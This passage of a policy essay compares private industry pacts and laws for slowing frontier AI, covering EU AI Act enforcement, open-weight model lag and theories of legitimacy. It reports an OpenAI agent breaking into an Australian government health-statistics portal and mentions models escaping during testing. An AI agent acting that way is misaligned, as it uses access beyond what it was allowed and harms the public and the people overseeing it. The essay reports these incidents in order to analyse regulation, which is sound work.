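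The Commission has to gather evidence before it can impose a penalty, so four months without one do not show that it is unwilling to act. It also faces political pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

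### Who shaped the code

Participants in the drafting did not have equal access. Companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the rules. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In June 2025, near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

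The third draft, in March 2025, weakened the code most clearly by making it optional for companies to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament protested and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly reversed the change by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, though these are still not among the four risks they must always assess. Lobbying may explain the narrower list, but the drafters may also have wanted to focus on catastrophic risks that companies could test for.

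In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited all working-group participants and observers to send written comments and promised to improve the text in response. This is a fair answer to the claim that outsiders had no voice, but it does not address the complaint that some companies could also give their views more privately.

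The companies got only some of what they wanted. The final code kept the rule against continuing with an unacceptable risk, and it kept outside evaluation. Businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act. The Commission refused for these models, but later obtained a delay for other parts. Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence against capture, because a company can weaken a text and still dislike the result. The companies seem to have softened the code without controlling it, much as they reduced their own obligations under the American state laws.

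### What the arrangement gains and loses

Meta cannot avoid the Act's duties while it sells its models in Europe, whereas a developer can decline to join a private pact. The Commission can also punish a company without its rivals' consent. In a pact, the members would have to penalise one another, and each might hesitate if it expected to need leniency later.

The Act also reduces the antitrust problem, because each company owes its duties to the Commission rather than to its competitors. The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, which is safer than the unsupervised meetings promised in the White House accord. European competition law still applies to anything the companies agree among themselves.

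The disadvantage is that legislation takes time. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before general-purpose models were a main concern, and gained the power to fine their developers more than five years later. Although they missed their May 2025 deadline, the experts wrote the code in about ten months. Putting the broad duties in a statute and the methods in a code should therefore make later changes faster, though the first version still needed the statute.

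The arrangement also depends heavily on the regulator's skill. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts advises them and can raise an alert that leads to an evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them. At a ministers' meeting on 1 December, Greece proposed using publicly supported European computing centres for this, according to the Greek news site Newsit. Without that capacity, the EU could have the legal right to inspect a model but lack the computers and staff to do it well.

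### Whether the Act can slow development

Neither the Act nor the code limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it. Required tests can delay a release in Europe, but developers could still race to build more capable models internally in the meantime, as they could under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described a stronger power on 1 December, saying that companies may not continue to develop, market or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. If company A had signed the code and the imaginary model Heron failed its test, A would have to reduce the risk before continuing. But A would judge the risk against its own criteria, and, as with an order under the FRONTIER Act, B and C would not have to stop.

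It is also doubtful that the Commission could enforce this rule during training. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the summer's test incidents out of reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reads the exemption more narrowly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will if a model escapes and affects the European market. The Act's preamble lends this reading some support by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. No court has ruled on the question. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after the model had escaped.

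An order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop its developer from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere, although losing European customers might persuade the company to hold back. The expert panel discussed recursive self-improvement at a special meeting on 9 October, but neither the Act nor the code restricts its pace. The EU could add a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes when it revises the code, without passing a new law. But companies could refuse to sign the revised code, and the Commission might be unable to apply it to a model that its developer had never released.

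## Reaching developers who are outside a pact, abroad or releasing open weights

Private pacts and national laws both leave some developers uncovered, and those developers can keep racing while the others hold back. A government can bind a domestic company that declines to join a pact. It can usually influence a foreign company only by controlling access to something the company wants, such as customers or chips. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither its competitors nor a government can get all the copies back.

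### Domestic companies that decline to join

An American pact would be most vulnerable if another leading American developer refused to join, because the leaders are so close in capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports figures from Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. The top position on Epoch's index of general capability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be companies replacing their own models. Even so, members that stopped could lose their lead to a strong domestic rival within weeks. Meta could be such a rival, since the founders of the planned Standards Authority expect to leave it out at first.

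Members could put mild pressure on a developer outside the pact by publishing their own safety results and inviting customers to compare. This might work better on a developer that sells to banks or hospitals than on one that competes mainly on price. Members could apply much more pressure through suppliers and investors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power as well as building models, and every developer also needs chips and funding. If suppliers and investors agreed to deal only with developers that kept the pact, few companies could stay out.

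Such an agreement could easily be an unlawful boycott. American law generally lets a company decide alone whom it will deal with, but it is much stricter when competitors jointly cut off another company or persuade suppliers to do so. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member would be automatically illegal (per se) only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model. Controlling that supply would make the pact's condition effective, but it would also increase the legal risk, because the pact might well then meet the Court's test.

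A statute avoids this problem because it also binds companies that decline to join a pact. Congress could require a licence to train or release any model above a threshold, and could require cloud providers to check that their largest customers had a licence.

### Cooperation against copying

Pact members can also make it harder for outsiders to learn from their models. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to many questions.

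Shared warnings are useful because a copier that one company blocks can turn to another. Copiers can collect large amounts of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that Anthropic has accused of copying its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from them.

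The arrangement shows that fierce competitors can cooperate against outsiders without waiting for a law. But it is weak evidence that they would keep to a more demanding pact, because stopping copiers protects their sales and a slowdown would reduce them.

The cooperation is probably lawful if the companies exchange technical signs of copying and each decides for itself which accounts to close. The legal risk rises if they agree on a list of customers that none of them will serve, and rises further if they add a developer for refusing to join a pact. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and added that it would have been unjustified even if the copying had been illegal. The designers had no copyright in their dresses, and AI developers' copyright claims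 against copiers are uncertain. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that developers accuse copiers of violating terms of service instead of copyright.

### Foreign companies and access to markets

A government cannot easily order a foreign company to stop training, but it can set conditions for doing business with its residents. The EU's AI Act already does this. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signalled in July that access to his country's market would also come with conditions.

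The case then became more urgent because an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory rules for frontier companies operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties:

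- secure models throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted the recommendations of a review into the incident. One option the review raised is to make it a criminal offence for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

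The plan is not yet law, and the government has not said which companies it would cover or how large the penalties would be. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a bill. Which developers the law reaches will depend heavily on how it defines "operating in Australia". The definition could easily cover OpenAI, which is helping to build a data centre near Sydney, but miss a Chinese developer whose weights Australians download from a website.

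Inspecting a laboratory on another continent is also difficult. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's suggestion that companies training abroad could satisfy the rules through the international network of AI safety institutes. The Australian institute already has an agreement with its British counterpart, described in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* by DSIT, the British technology ministry. Australia might therefore rely on an ally's inspection instead of doing its own.

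A developer may leave a small market rather than comply with its rules. Suppose safety rules would cost a developer $2 billion a year, and it earns $500 million a year in each of six countries. If only one country imposed the rules, the developer would leave it. If all six did, leaving would lose it $3 billion a year, so it would do better to comply. But if three of them offered easier terms, leaving the other three would lose it only $1.5 billion, less than the cost of complying.

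Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose pooling markets in this way. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr want the countries to agree on a programme by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

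The countries would have to be willing to do without the models they threatened to exclude, and the United States could cut off access first. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the committee says that American export controls briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models in June. Customers who lose access may also turn to developers outside the pact with fewer safeguards. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access were already encouraging people to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

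Export controls on chips can slow a foreign developer that has no interest in a country's market. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It doubts that Chinese developers will narrow the capability gap much in the next two or three years, largely because of the controls, though they could smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. But the controls do not make the models that Chinese developers still build any safer.

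Only the Chinese government can bind Chinese developers at home, so putting them under the same limits as American companies would require matching Chinese law, probably under a treaty. A private pact is a poor substitute, because American competitors could not enforce it in China. Zhipu did not keep the promise it made in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never made that promise.

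### Weights that anyone can download

People who download a model's weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A pact could commit the developer not to publish its next model, and a regulator could order it to take down the current one, but the copies would remain. Licence terms help little because, as TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* notes, they are hard to enforce after a download.

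The most useful controls therefore apply before the weights are published. A law could require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities first, and pact members could promise to do the same. Developers often leave time for such tests between releasing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later that month. @IT reports that these delays are getting longer, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety reviews. A developer that found a serious danger during the delay could still keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service.

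Governments could also exert some control through the companies that host the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Most people who want to use it must therefore rent access. A government could require hosts to identify large customers, watch for attacks, or refuse to run a model that had failed a test.

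Customers could switch to a host in another country, because almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model. Hosting controls also become less effective as models small enough to run on consumer hardware improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites its 2025 finding that such models match the frontier's performance within a year.

A pact would struggle to get the hosts to cooperate. In late July, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia then published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of the week, according to @IT. The same article gives a good reason for caution about broad bans. When Hugging Face was attacked, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with an open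 Chinese model.

Attackers can use such models too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time. Delivering security updates faster would reduce this danger no matter who built the model.

### How far behind the outsiders are

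The time a pact could gain depends on how far outsiders lag behind its members. Epoch AI measured this lag by comparing the best open-weight model with earlier closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if a tie could not be statistically ruled out. AISI measured the lag using 70 cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks on networks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, used METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

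The most recent estimate is from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks when open models reach scores that closed models had already achieved. A HeadTopics summary in Japanese gives his figures up to 3 December. *How far behind are open models?* instead compares public tests, which developers can study in advance, with private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
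| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, data to 1 September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

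Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind closed models when it came out. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had beaten Kimi's score. The lag therefore grows between open releases and shrinks suddenly when a new one appears.

The private tests suggest that the usual figures make open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for public benchmarks. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead. However, AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

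Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly show how far behind Chinese developers are. Epoch AI's earlier comparison put all Chinese models, open and closed, an average of seven months behind since 2023. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Moonshot released a model rivalling the American leaders on key benchmarks only ten weeks later. But those benchmarks did not measure dangerous cyber capability, and Epoch's October figure for cyber is still just within Amodei's range.

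### How long members could stand still

Suppose outsiders are four months behind the pact's members and keep progressing at the field's previous speed. If the members stop and the outsiders need nothing from them, the outsiders will catch up in four months. If the members slow to half speed, the outsiders will gain half a month each month and catch up in eight. If the members slow to 90 per cent of normal speed, they will stay ahead for 40 months.

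Slowing down gives members no more time for safety than stopping does. When the outsiders catch up, members are four months behind where they would otherwise have been in either case. Members can use up the lag all at once by stopping or gradually by slowing down.

Four months may be an underestimate. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, outsiders would need about eight months to close the gap. But Mozilla calculates that open models are improving about 1.4 times as fast as closed ones, and if that continued, outsiders would need only about three months.

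The answer also changes if the outsiders depend on copying. Let c be the share of their normal progress that comes from members' models and methods. Assume that copying becomes less useful in proportion as the gap closes. The outsiders' speed, as a fraction of normal, is then

(1 − c) + c × (remaining gap ÷ original gap).

If half of the outsiders' progress depends on copying the members, they start at full speed, slow to three-quarters speed when half the gap remains, and are at half speed when they catch up. If a share c of their progress depends on copying and they start L months behind, catching up takes (L/c) × ln(1/(1−c)) months. If the members also block all copying from the first day, the outsiders progress at 1 − c of full speed throughout and need L/(1−c) months.

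| Share of outsiders' progress that depends on copying | Time to match members if copying continues | Time if members block all copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 7.4 months | 16 months |
| All | Gap shrinks but never closes | Gap stays the same |

The twelve months that a follower six months behind needs in Gan's model correspond to a share of about 80 per cent.

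The real share is probably lower. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. A distilled model may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and learning to reason across many kinds of task usually still takes large-scale training by trial and error. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying contributed little, if anything, to the model. Another Interconnects article credits the training environments that Chinese developers build themselves.

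Developers can also copy a method without copying a model's answers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If members stopped developing new models, outsiders would have fewer new methods to imitate, even if members kept selling their existing models. A standstill of four to eight months therefore seems plausible, but a 16-month one does not.

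### Whether outsiders make a pact futile

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. The same argument applies to a pact, since a careless outsider could build the dangerous system while the members waited.

Suppose a dangerous capability is six months of normal progress beyond the leading models. Without a pact, the members reach it in month 6 and the outsiders in month 10. If the members stop permanently and the outsiders are fully independent, the capability first appears in month 10, four months later than without a pact, but an outsider is the first to have it. If half the outsiders' progress depends on copying the members, they catch up after 5.5 months, continue at half speed and reach the capability after about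 17.5 months.

A pact among the leaders would therefore gain time even if no outsider joined. Members could study their current models, and software companies could repair weaknesses before open models became able to exploit them. Members could then resume before the outsiders caught up, with better safeguards and still with far more computing power. Sacks's argument is stronger against a long halt than against a short one.

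But a four-month lag is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Members could pause for a year without being overtaken only if outsiders were slowed to a third of their normal speed. The lag may also be shrinking, since AISI estimated that the cyber lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

Developers abroad limit an American statute in the same way they limit a pact, so their existence alone is not a reason to prefer a pact. A statute would still have an advantage at home. A pact that left out one leading American company might gain only a few weeks, while a law covering every American frontier developer would gain about four months, which is how far the open-weight developers lag behind. Gaining much more time than that would require slowing developers abroad through chip controls or an agreement with China, and both depend on governments.

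## Legitimacy, accountability and timing across the cases

Private pacts and national laws both have trouble reaching developers abroad, so the choice between them depends largely on the other criteria. The table scores the main cases on all five criteria. Coverage counts only companies active in an arrangement's own market, so the state laws score high even though they do not bind a developer that stays in China. The scores are all matters of judgement, and those for plans describe the design.

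| Arrangement | Coverage | Enforceability | Legitimacy and accountability | Speed and adaptability | Effect on later law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety promises, 2023 to 2026 | Medium | Low | Low | High | Helped |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Unclear |
| INPO | High | High | Medium | High | Worked alongside existing law |
| American smog agreement | High | High | Low | High | Delayed |
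| German diesel agreement | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Unclear |
| California emissions agreement | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Helped |
| Pausing scheme with a mutual auditor | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Untested |
| September 2026 call to slow down | Medium | Low | Low | Low so far | Unclear |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Unclear |
| White House accord | Medium | Low | Low | High | Unclear |
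| Paris call | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | High | Medium | High | Medium | Helped |
| EU AI Act and code | High | Medium | High | Medium | Probably helped |

Adding up the ratings in a row would be misleading. The smog agreement would rank near the top because almost every car maker belonged and members quickly noticed breaches, but both strengths made it more harmful, since the companies were using it to hold back pollution control.

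Private action is not always faster than law. Nuclear utilities formed INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, but chemical makers took several years after Bhopal to create Responsible Care. In September 2026, three rival executives answered Amodei within hours, but no joint limit had followed by early December. California took only a year to replace the vetoed SB 1047 with a weaker law. The EU has a middling score because its statute took years, while experts wrote its code in ten months.

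INPO's legitimacy score is also open to dispute. A public agency backs INPO and can act on what it knows, but people who live near a reactor cannot see how INPO ranks it. The state laws get a medium score for enforceability because they require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, though they would score low if they relied on fines alone.

### The right to restrain and the right to race

A pacing agreement among four companies would affect when everyone else gets more capable AI. Patients might wait longer for a drug that AI could help discover, without having been consulted. Companies that race also decide, without consulting the public, how much risk it bears and how long it has to prepare. The lack of a public mandate is therefore a reason to want a public decision, but not by itself a reason to prefer racing.

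A company that races alone faces rivals who may offer something better, and a pact between companies weakens that check. However, companies can usually end a delay, whereas nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This favours restraint only if the danger is real and the delay is no longer than necessary, because people who die waiting for a drug do not benefit when it arrives.

How much authority a pact needs depends on whom it controls. A company can postpone its own model without asking anyone, and customers have no general right to a better model by a certain date. When competitors promise each other to wait, they also take away their customers' chance to get one from someone else. If they persuade chip makers to cut off a developer that refused to join, they are governing a company that never agreed to their rules. Members' consent does less to justify a pact the more it restricts people outside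 it.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose standards of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules without being subject to a world democracy. They call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right.

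An institution has the right to rule only if its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing breaches. The people subject to those rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. A club member has such a reason because he agreed to follow the club's rules. Members of a pacing pact would have the same reason, but outsiders and the public would need a different one.

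Buchanan and Keohane call their test the Complex Standard. It has three parts:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights consent to the institution on an ongoing basis.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and broadly does what it claims to do.
- It gives outsiders the information to check all this, and lets them challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

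The more fully an institution meets the three conditions in the second part, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It can fail one or two and still be legitimate if there is no acceptable alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the failure.

A private pacing pact would struggle to meet the first part of the standard, since the Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption. It would also start with little reason to trust that members would do what they claim, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and the White House signatories left public evidence of keeping only about half of their promises. The best argument for the pact would be comparative benefit, since a flawed agreement may be better than none if Congress will not act and the danger is close. That argument weakens once a law that binds every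 developer becomes a realistic prospect, so the standard supports a pact mainly as a temporary measure.

Keohane later relaxed the standards for places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. The United States has a government that can legislate, so American companies have less claim to the relaxed standards for a domestic pact than for an international one.

In Buchanan and Keohane's account, accountability requires standards, information for judging whether conduct meets them, and someone able to penalize failures. A developer's own safety policy supplies written standards, but the company holds most of the information and no outsider can penalize it for falling short. INPO has all three elements, but the people who judge an operator are mostly other operators. It matters who does the judging. The World Bank was long highly accountable to its biggest donor countries,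 but that accountability did little for the people its decisions affected.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that outsiders should presume an institution is illegitimate if it keeps withholding what they need to judge it. Similarly, a buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with a used car if the seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect it. AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than the car seller, because some test results would help an attacker. That justifies keeping those results from the public, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide what they mean.

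### Firms as political actors

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argued in articles from 2007 and 2011 that companies become political actors when they take on public tasks that states cannot or will not perform. Multinationals do this when they set labour standards for suppliers in countries with weak governments. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Scherer and Palazzo hold that such companies must defend their decisions in public discussion with the people affected, because profit and obedience to the law are not enough to justify their conduct. On this view, an AI developer could take part in setting limits, provided it argued for them openly and changed them when critics had the better case.

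The usual objection is that discussion does not give a company a democratic mandate, because critics can address a chief executive but cannot vote him out. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, raises this objection to the principles Anthropic writes for its Claude models. Publishing them makes them transparent, but he argues that it does not give them democratic authorization, and that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy." He wants members of the public to help draft such documents, and notes that Anthropic's own research has shown that public input can work. The public could also help draft a pact, though setting a limit on dangerous capabilities requires technical and sometimes secret information that writing general principles of conduct does not.

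*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the leading developers' voluntary commitments fail on both legitimacy and accountability, because the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. It also states that no institution can compel a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. This second claim was already too strong in April 2026, when governments could restrict exports, and it is less accurate now that the European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the EU market. The criticism of self-assessment still holds wherever outsiders have no power to correct the companies' assessments.

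A second objection comes from Buchanan and Keohane, who warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The warning would count against asking AI developers to solve every social problem that AI touches. It counts little against a duty to seek restraint, because the developers create the risk. But that duty concerns their own work and gives them no authority over anyone else's.

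Private bodies can still have some role without a mandate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for rules with public authorship "or credible substitutes for it". These include co-regulation, binding legal limits on the rules companies write, and ways for affected people to contest them. As planned, the Standards Authority does not meet this description, but it could if a public agency supervised it.

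The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) defends private standards on different grounds. It argues that companies competing on quality have to please consumers, who act as a "shadow electorate" and may be as representative as the narrow interests that shape agency rules. This argument is stronger for product quality than for catastrophic risk. Subscribers can leave a company whose chatbot gives poor answers, but many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the company's customers.

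For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Respondents preferred proposals that prioritized safety to those that prioritized innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points, but they preferred government authority to self-regulation by only about 3 points. If the two effects add up, respondents would usually choose a private scheme aimed at safety over a public one aimed at innovation.

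The smaller preference also varied by country. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about limits on training, so the results are only indirect evidence about a pacing pact. They suggest that the public might tolerate a private pact that made AI safer, but that would not give the companies a right to impose one.

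### Duties where the law is missing

The philosopher Joseph Heath bases companies' duties on the reason for letting them compete for profit, which is that competition usually gives people more of what they want at a lower cost. Competition fails to do this when a company makes others bear its costs, hides what its customers need to know, or suppresses its competitors. Under Heath's market-failures approach, companies should not profit from these failures, even where the law allows it.

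On Heath's approach, a developer that gains speed by exposing the public to a possible catastrophe is making others bear the risk, so it should hold back without waiting for a statute. But a pact to restrict output can create a market failure of its own by letting members charge more for less, so the approach supports a limit only as far as the danger requires. Companies also should not put up barriers against newcomers or oppose regulation that would correct a market failure. A developer that signed a pact while funding a campaign against safety laws would break the second of these rules.

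In a 2011 article on business ethics as self-regulation, Wayne Norman argues that the principles that justify regulation should also guide companies where regulation stops. Laws will always leave gaps, because legislators cannot foresee every case and regulators often know less than the companies. In Norman's view, a company in such a gap should ask what a good rule would require and, in general, follow it.

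Norman's approach can be hard to apply, as Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one shows. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14. If 60 days is the right rule, Norman's approach seems to require Anthropic to observe it now. Anthropic can give its usual answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful company. That answer is reasonable, but it commits Anthropic to working for a legal minimum for all companies.

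Economists' theory of the second best raises a related difficulty for Heath. When a market has several failures, correcting one may make the overall result worse, so a careful developer that stops while others race may make the field more dangerous. This weakens the case for unlimited restraint by one company and strengthens the case for shared restraint among rivals.

Heath's and Norman's arguments together support a duty for companies to hold back, admit evaluators and seek a common rule. But neither argument shows that the companies may enforce that rule against people who did not agree to it.

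### When legislatures do not act

Companies often answer the mandate objection by saying that legislatures are no better. Congress had still passed no frontier safety law by December 2026, and the industry helped remove demanding terms from the state laws. *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?* (de Bettignies and Robinson, 2015) attributes companies' responsible behavior to the inefficiency of regulation. If the only alternative is no limit, a private limit may do more for the public.

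Legislatures also have a mandate only from their own voters. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. An American law on the pace of AI would affect the safety of people in Kenya and Brazil, who have no vote in Congress. The law would still have a better claim to authority than a pact, but the difference is smaller for Kenyans and Brazilians than for Americans.

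Public inaction is only a limited excuse for a private pact. A legislature does not authorise a pact by failing to act. Nor has Congress clearly chosen to leave AI unregulated, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. The excuse is also much weaker for a developer that helped cause the delay by opposing workable bills for years than for one that supported them.

Legislators and the public can correct a bad statute through elections, courts and amendment, but nobody outside a private pact has comparable power over its members. A slow legislature can therefore justify starting with a private agreement, but not relying on one indefinitely.

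### How voluntary action forestalls a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can prevent a law by acting first. The companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether a stricter law is worth the cost of organising and lobbying for it. If citizens organise, both sides try to influence how strict the law will be.

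Companies in this model deter citizens from entering politics by making them better off without a law, whereas a monopolist usually deters a new competitor by making entry less profitable. The companies can offer less than the law would, because citizens save the cost of campaigning for it.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If the companies voluntarily provide 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public therefore does not campaign, and it gains 7 instead of 6.

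Let B be the value of the law to the public, C the cost of the campaign and v the value of what the companies provide. A campaign is worthwhile when B − v is greater than C, so the companies can prevent it by providing B − C, which is 6 in this example. The public would have gained the same amount from the law after paying for the campaign. In this simple version, forestalling the law cannot leave the public worse off as long as it knows what it is getting. The fuller model also counts what the companies spend on influence, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which some people gain and nobody loses.

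If the promise is false and the companies deliver 3 instead of 7, the public gets 3, when campaigning would have left it with 6. If the public expects them to deliver 7 with probability h and 3 otherwise, not campaigning is worth 3 + 4h, which reaches 6 only when h is at least 75 per cent. Developers' past record does not obviously justify that much confidence. Companies left evidence of keeping an average of 53 per cent of their White House promises. If they delivered the same share of a promise worth 7, the public would get only 3.7. The comparison is rough because missing evidence does not prove a broken promise.

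Companies can also cheat by making the campaign for a law more expensive. If their political spending raises the campaign's cost from 4 to 8, the law nets the public only 2, so the companies need to provide only 2 to stop the campaign. The public would be 4 worse off than in the original example, even though every promise was honest. Voluntary measures are therefore most suspicious when the companies offering them are also paying to defeat a law.

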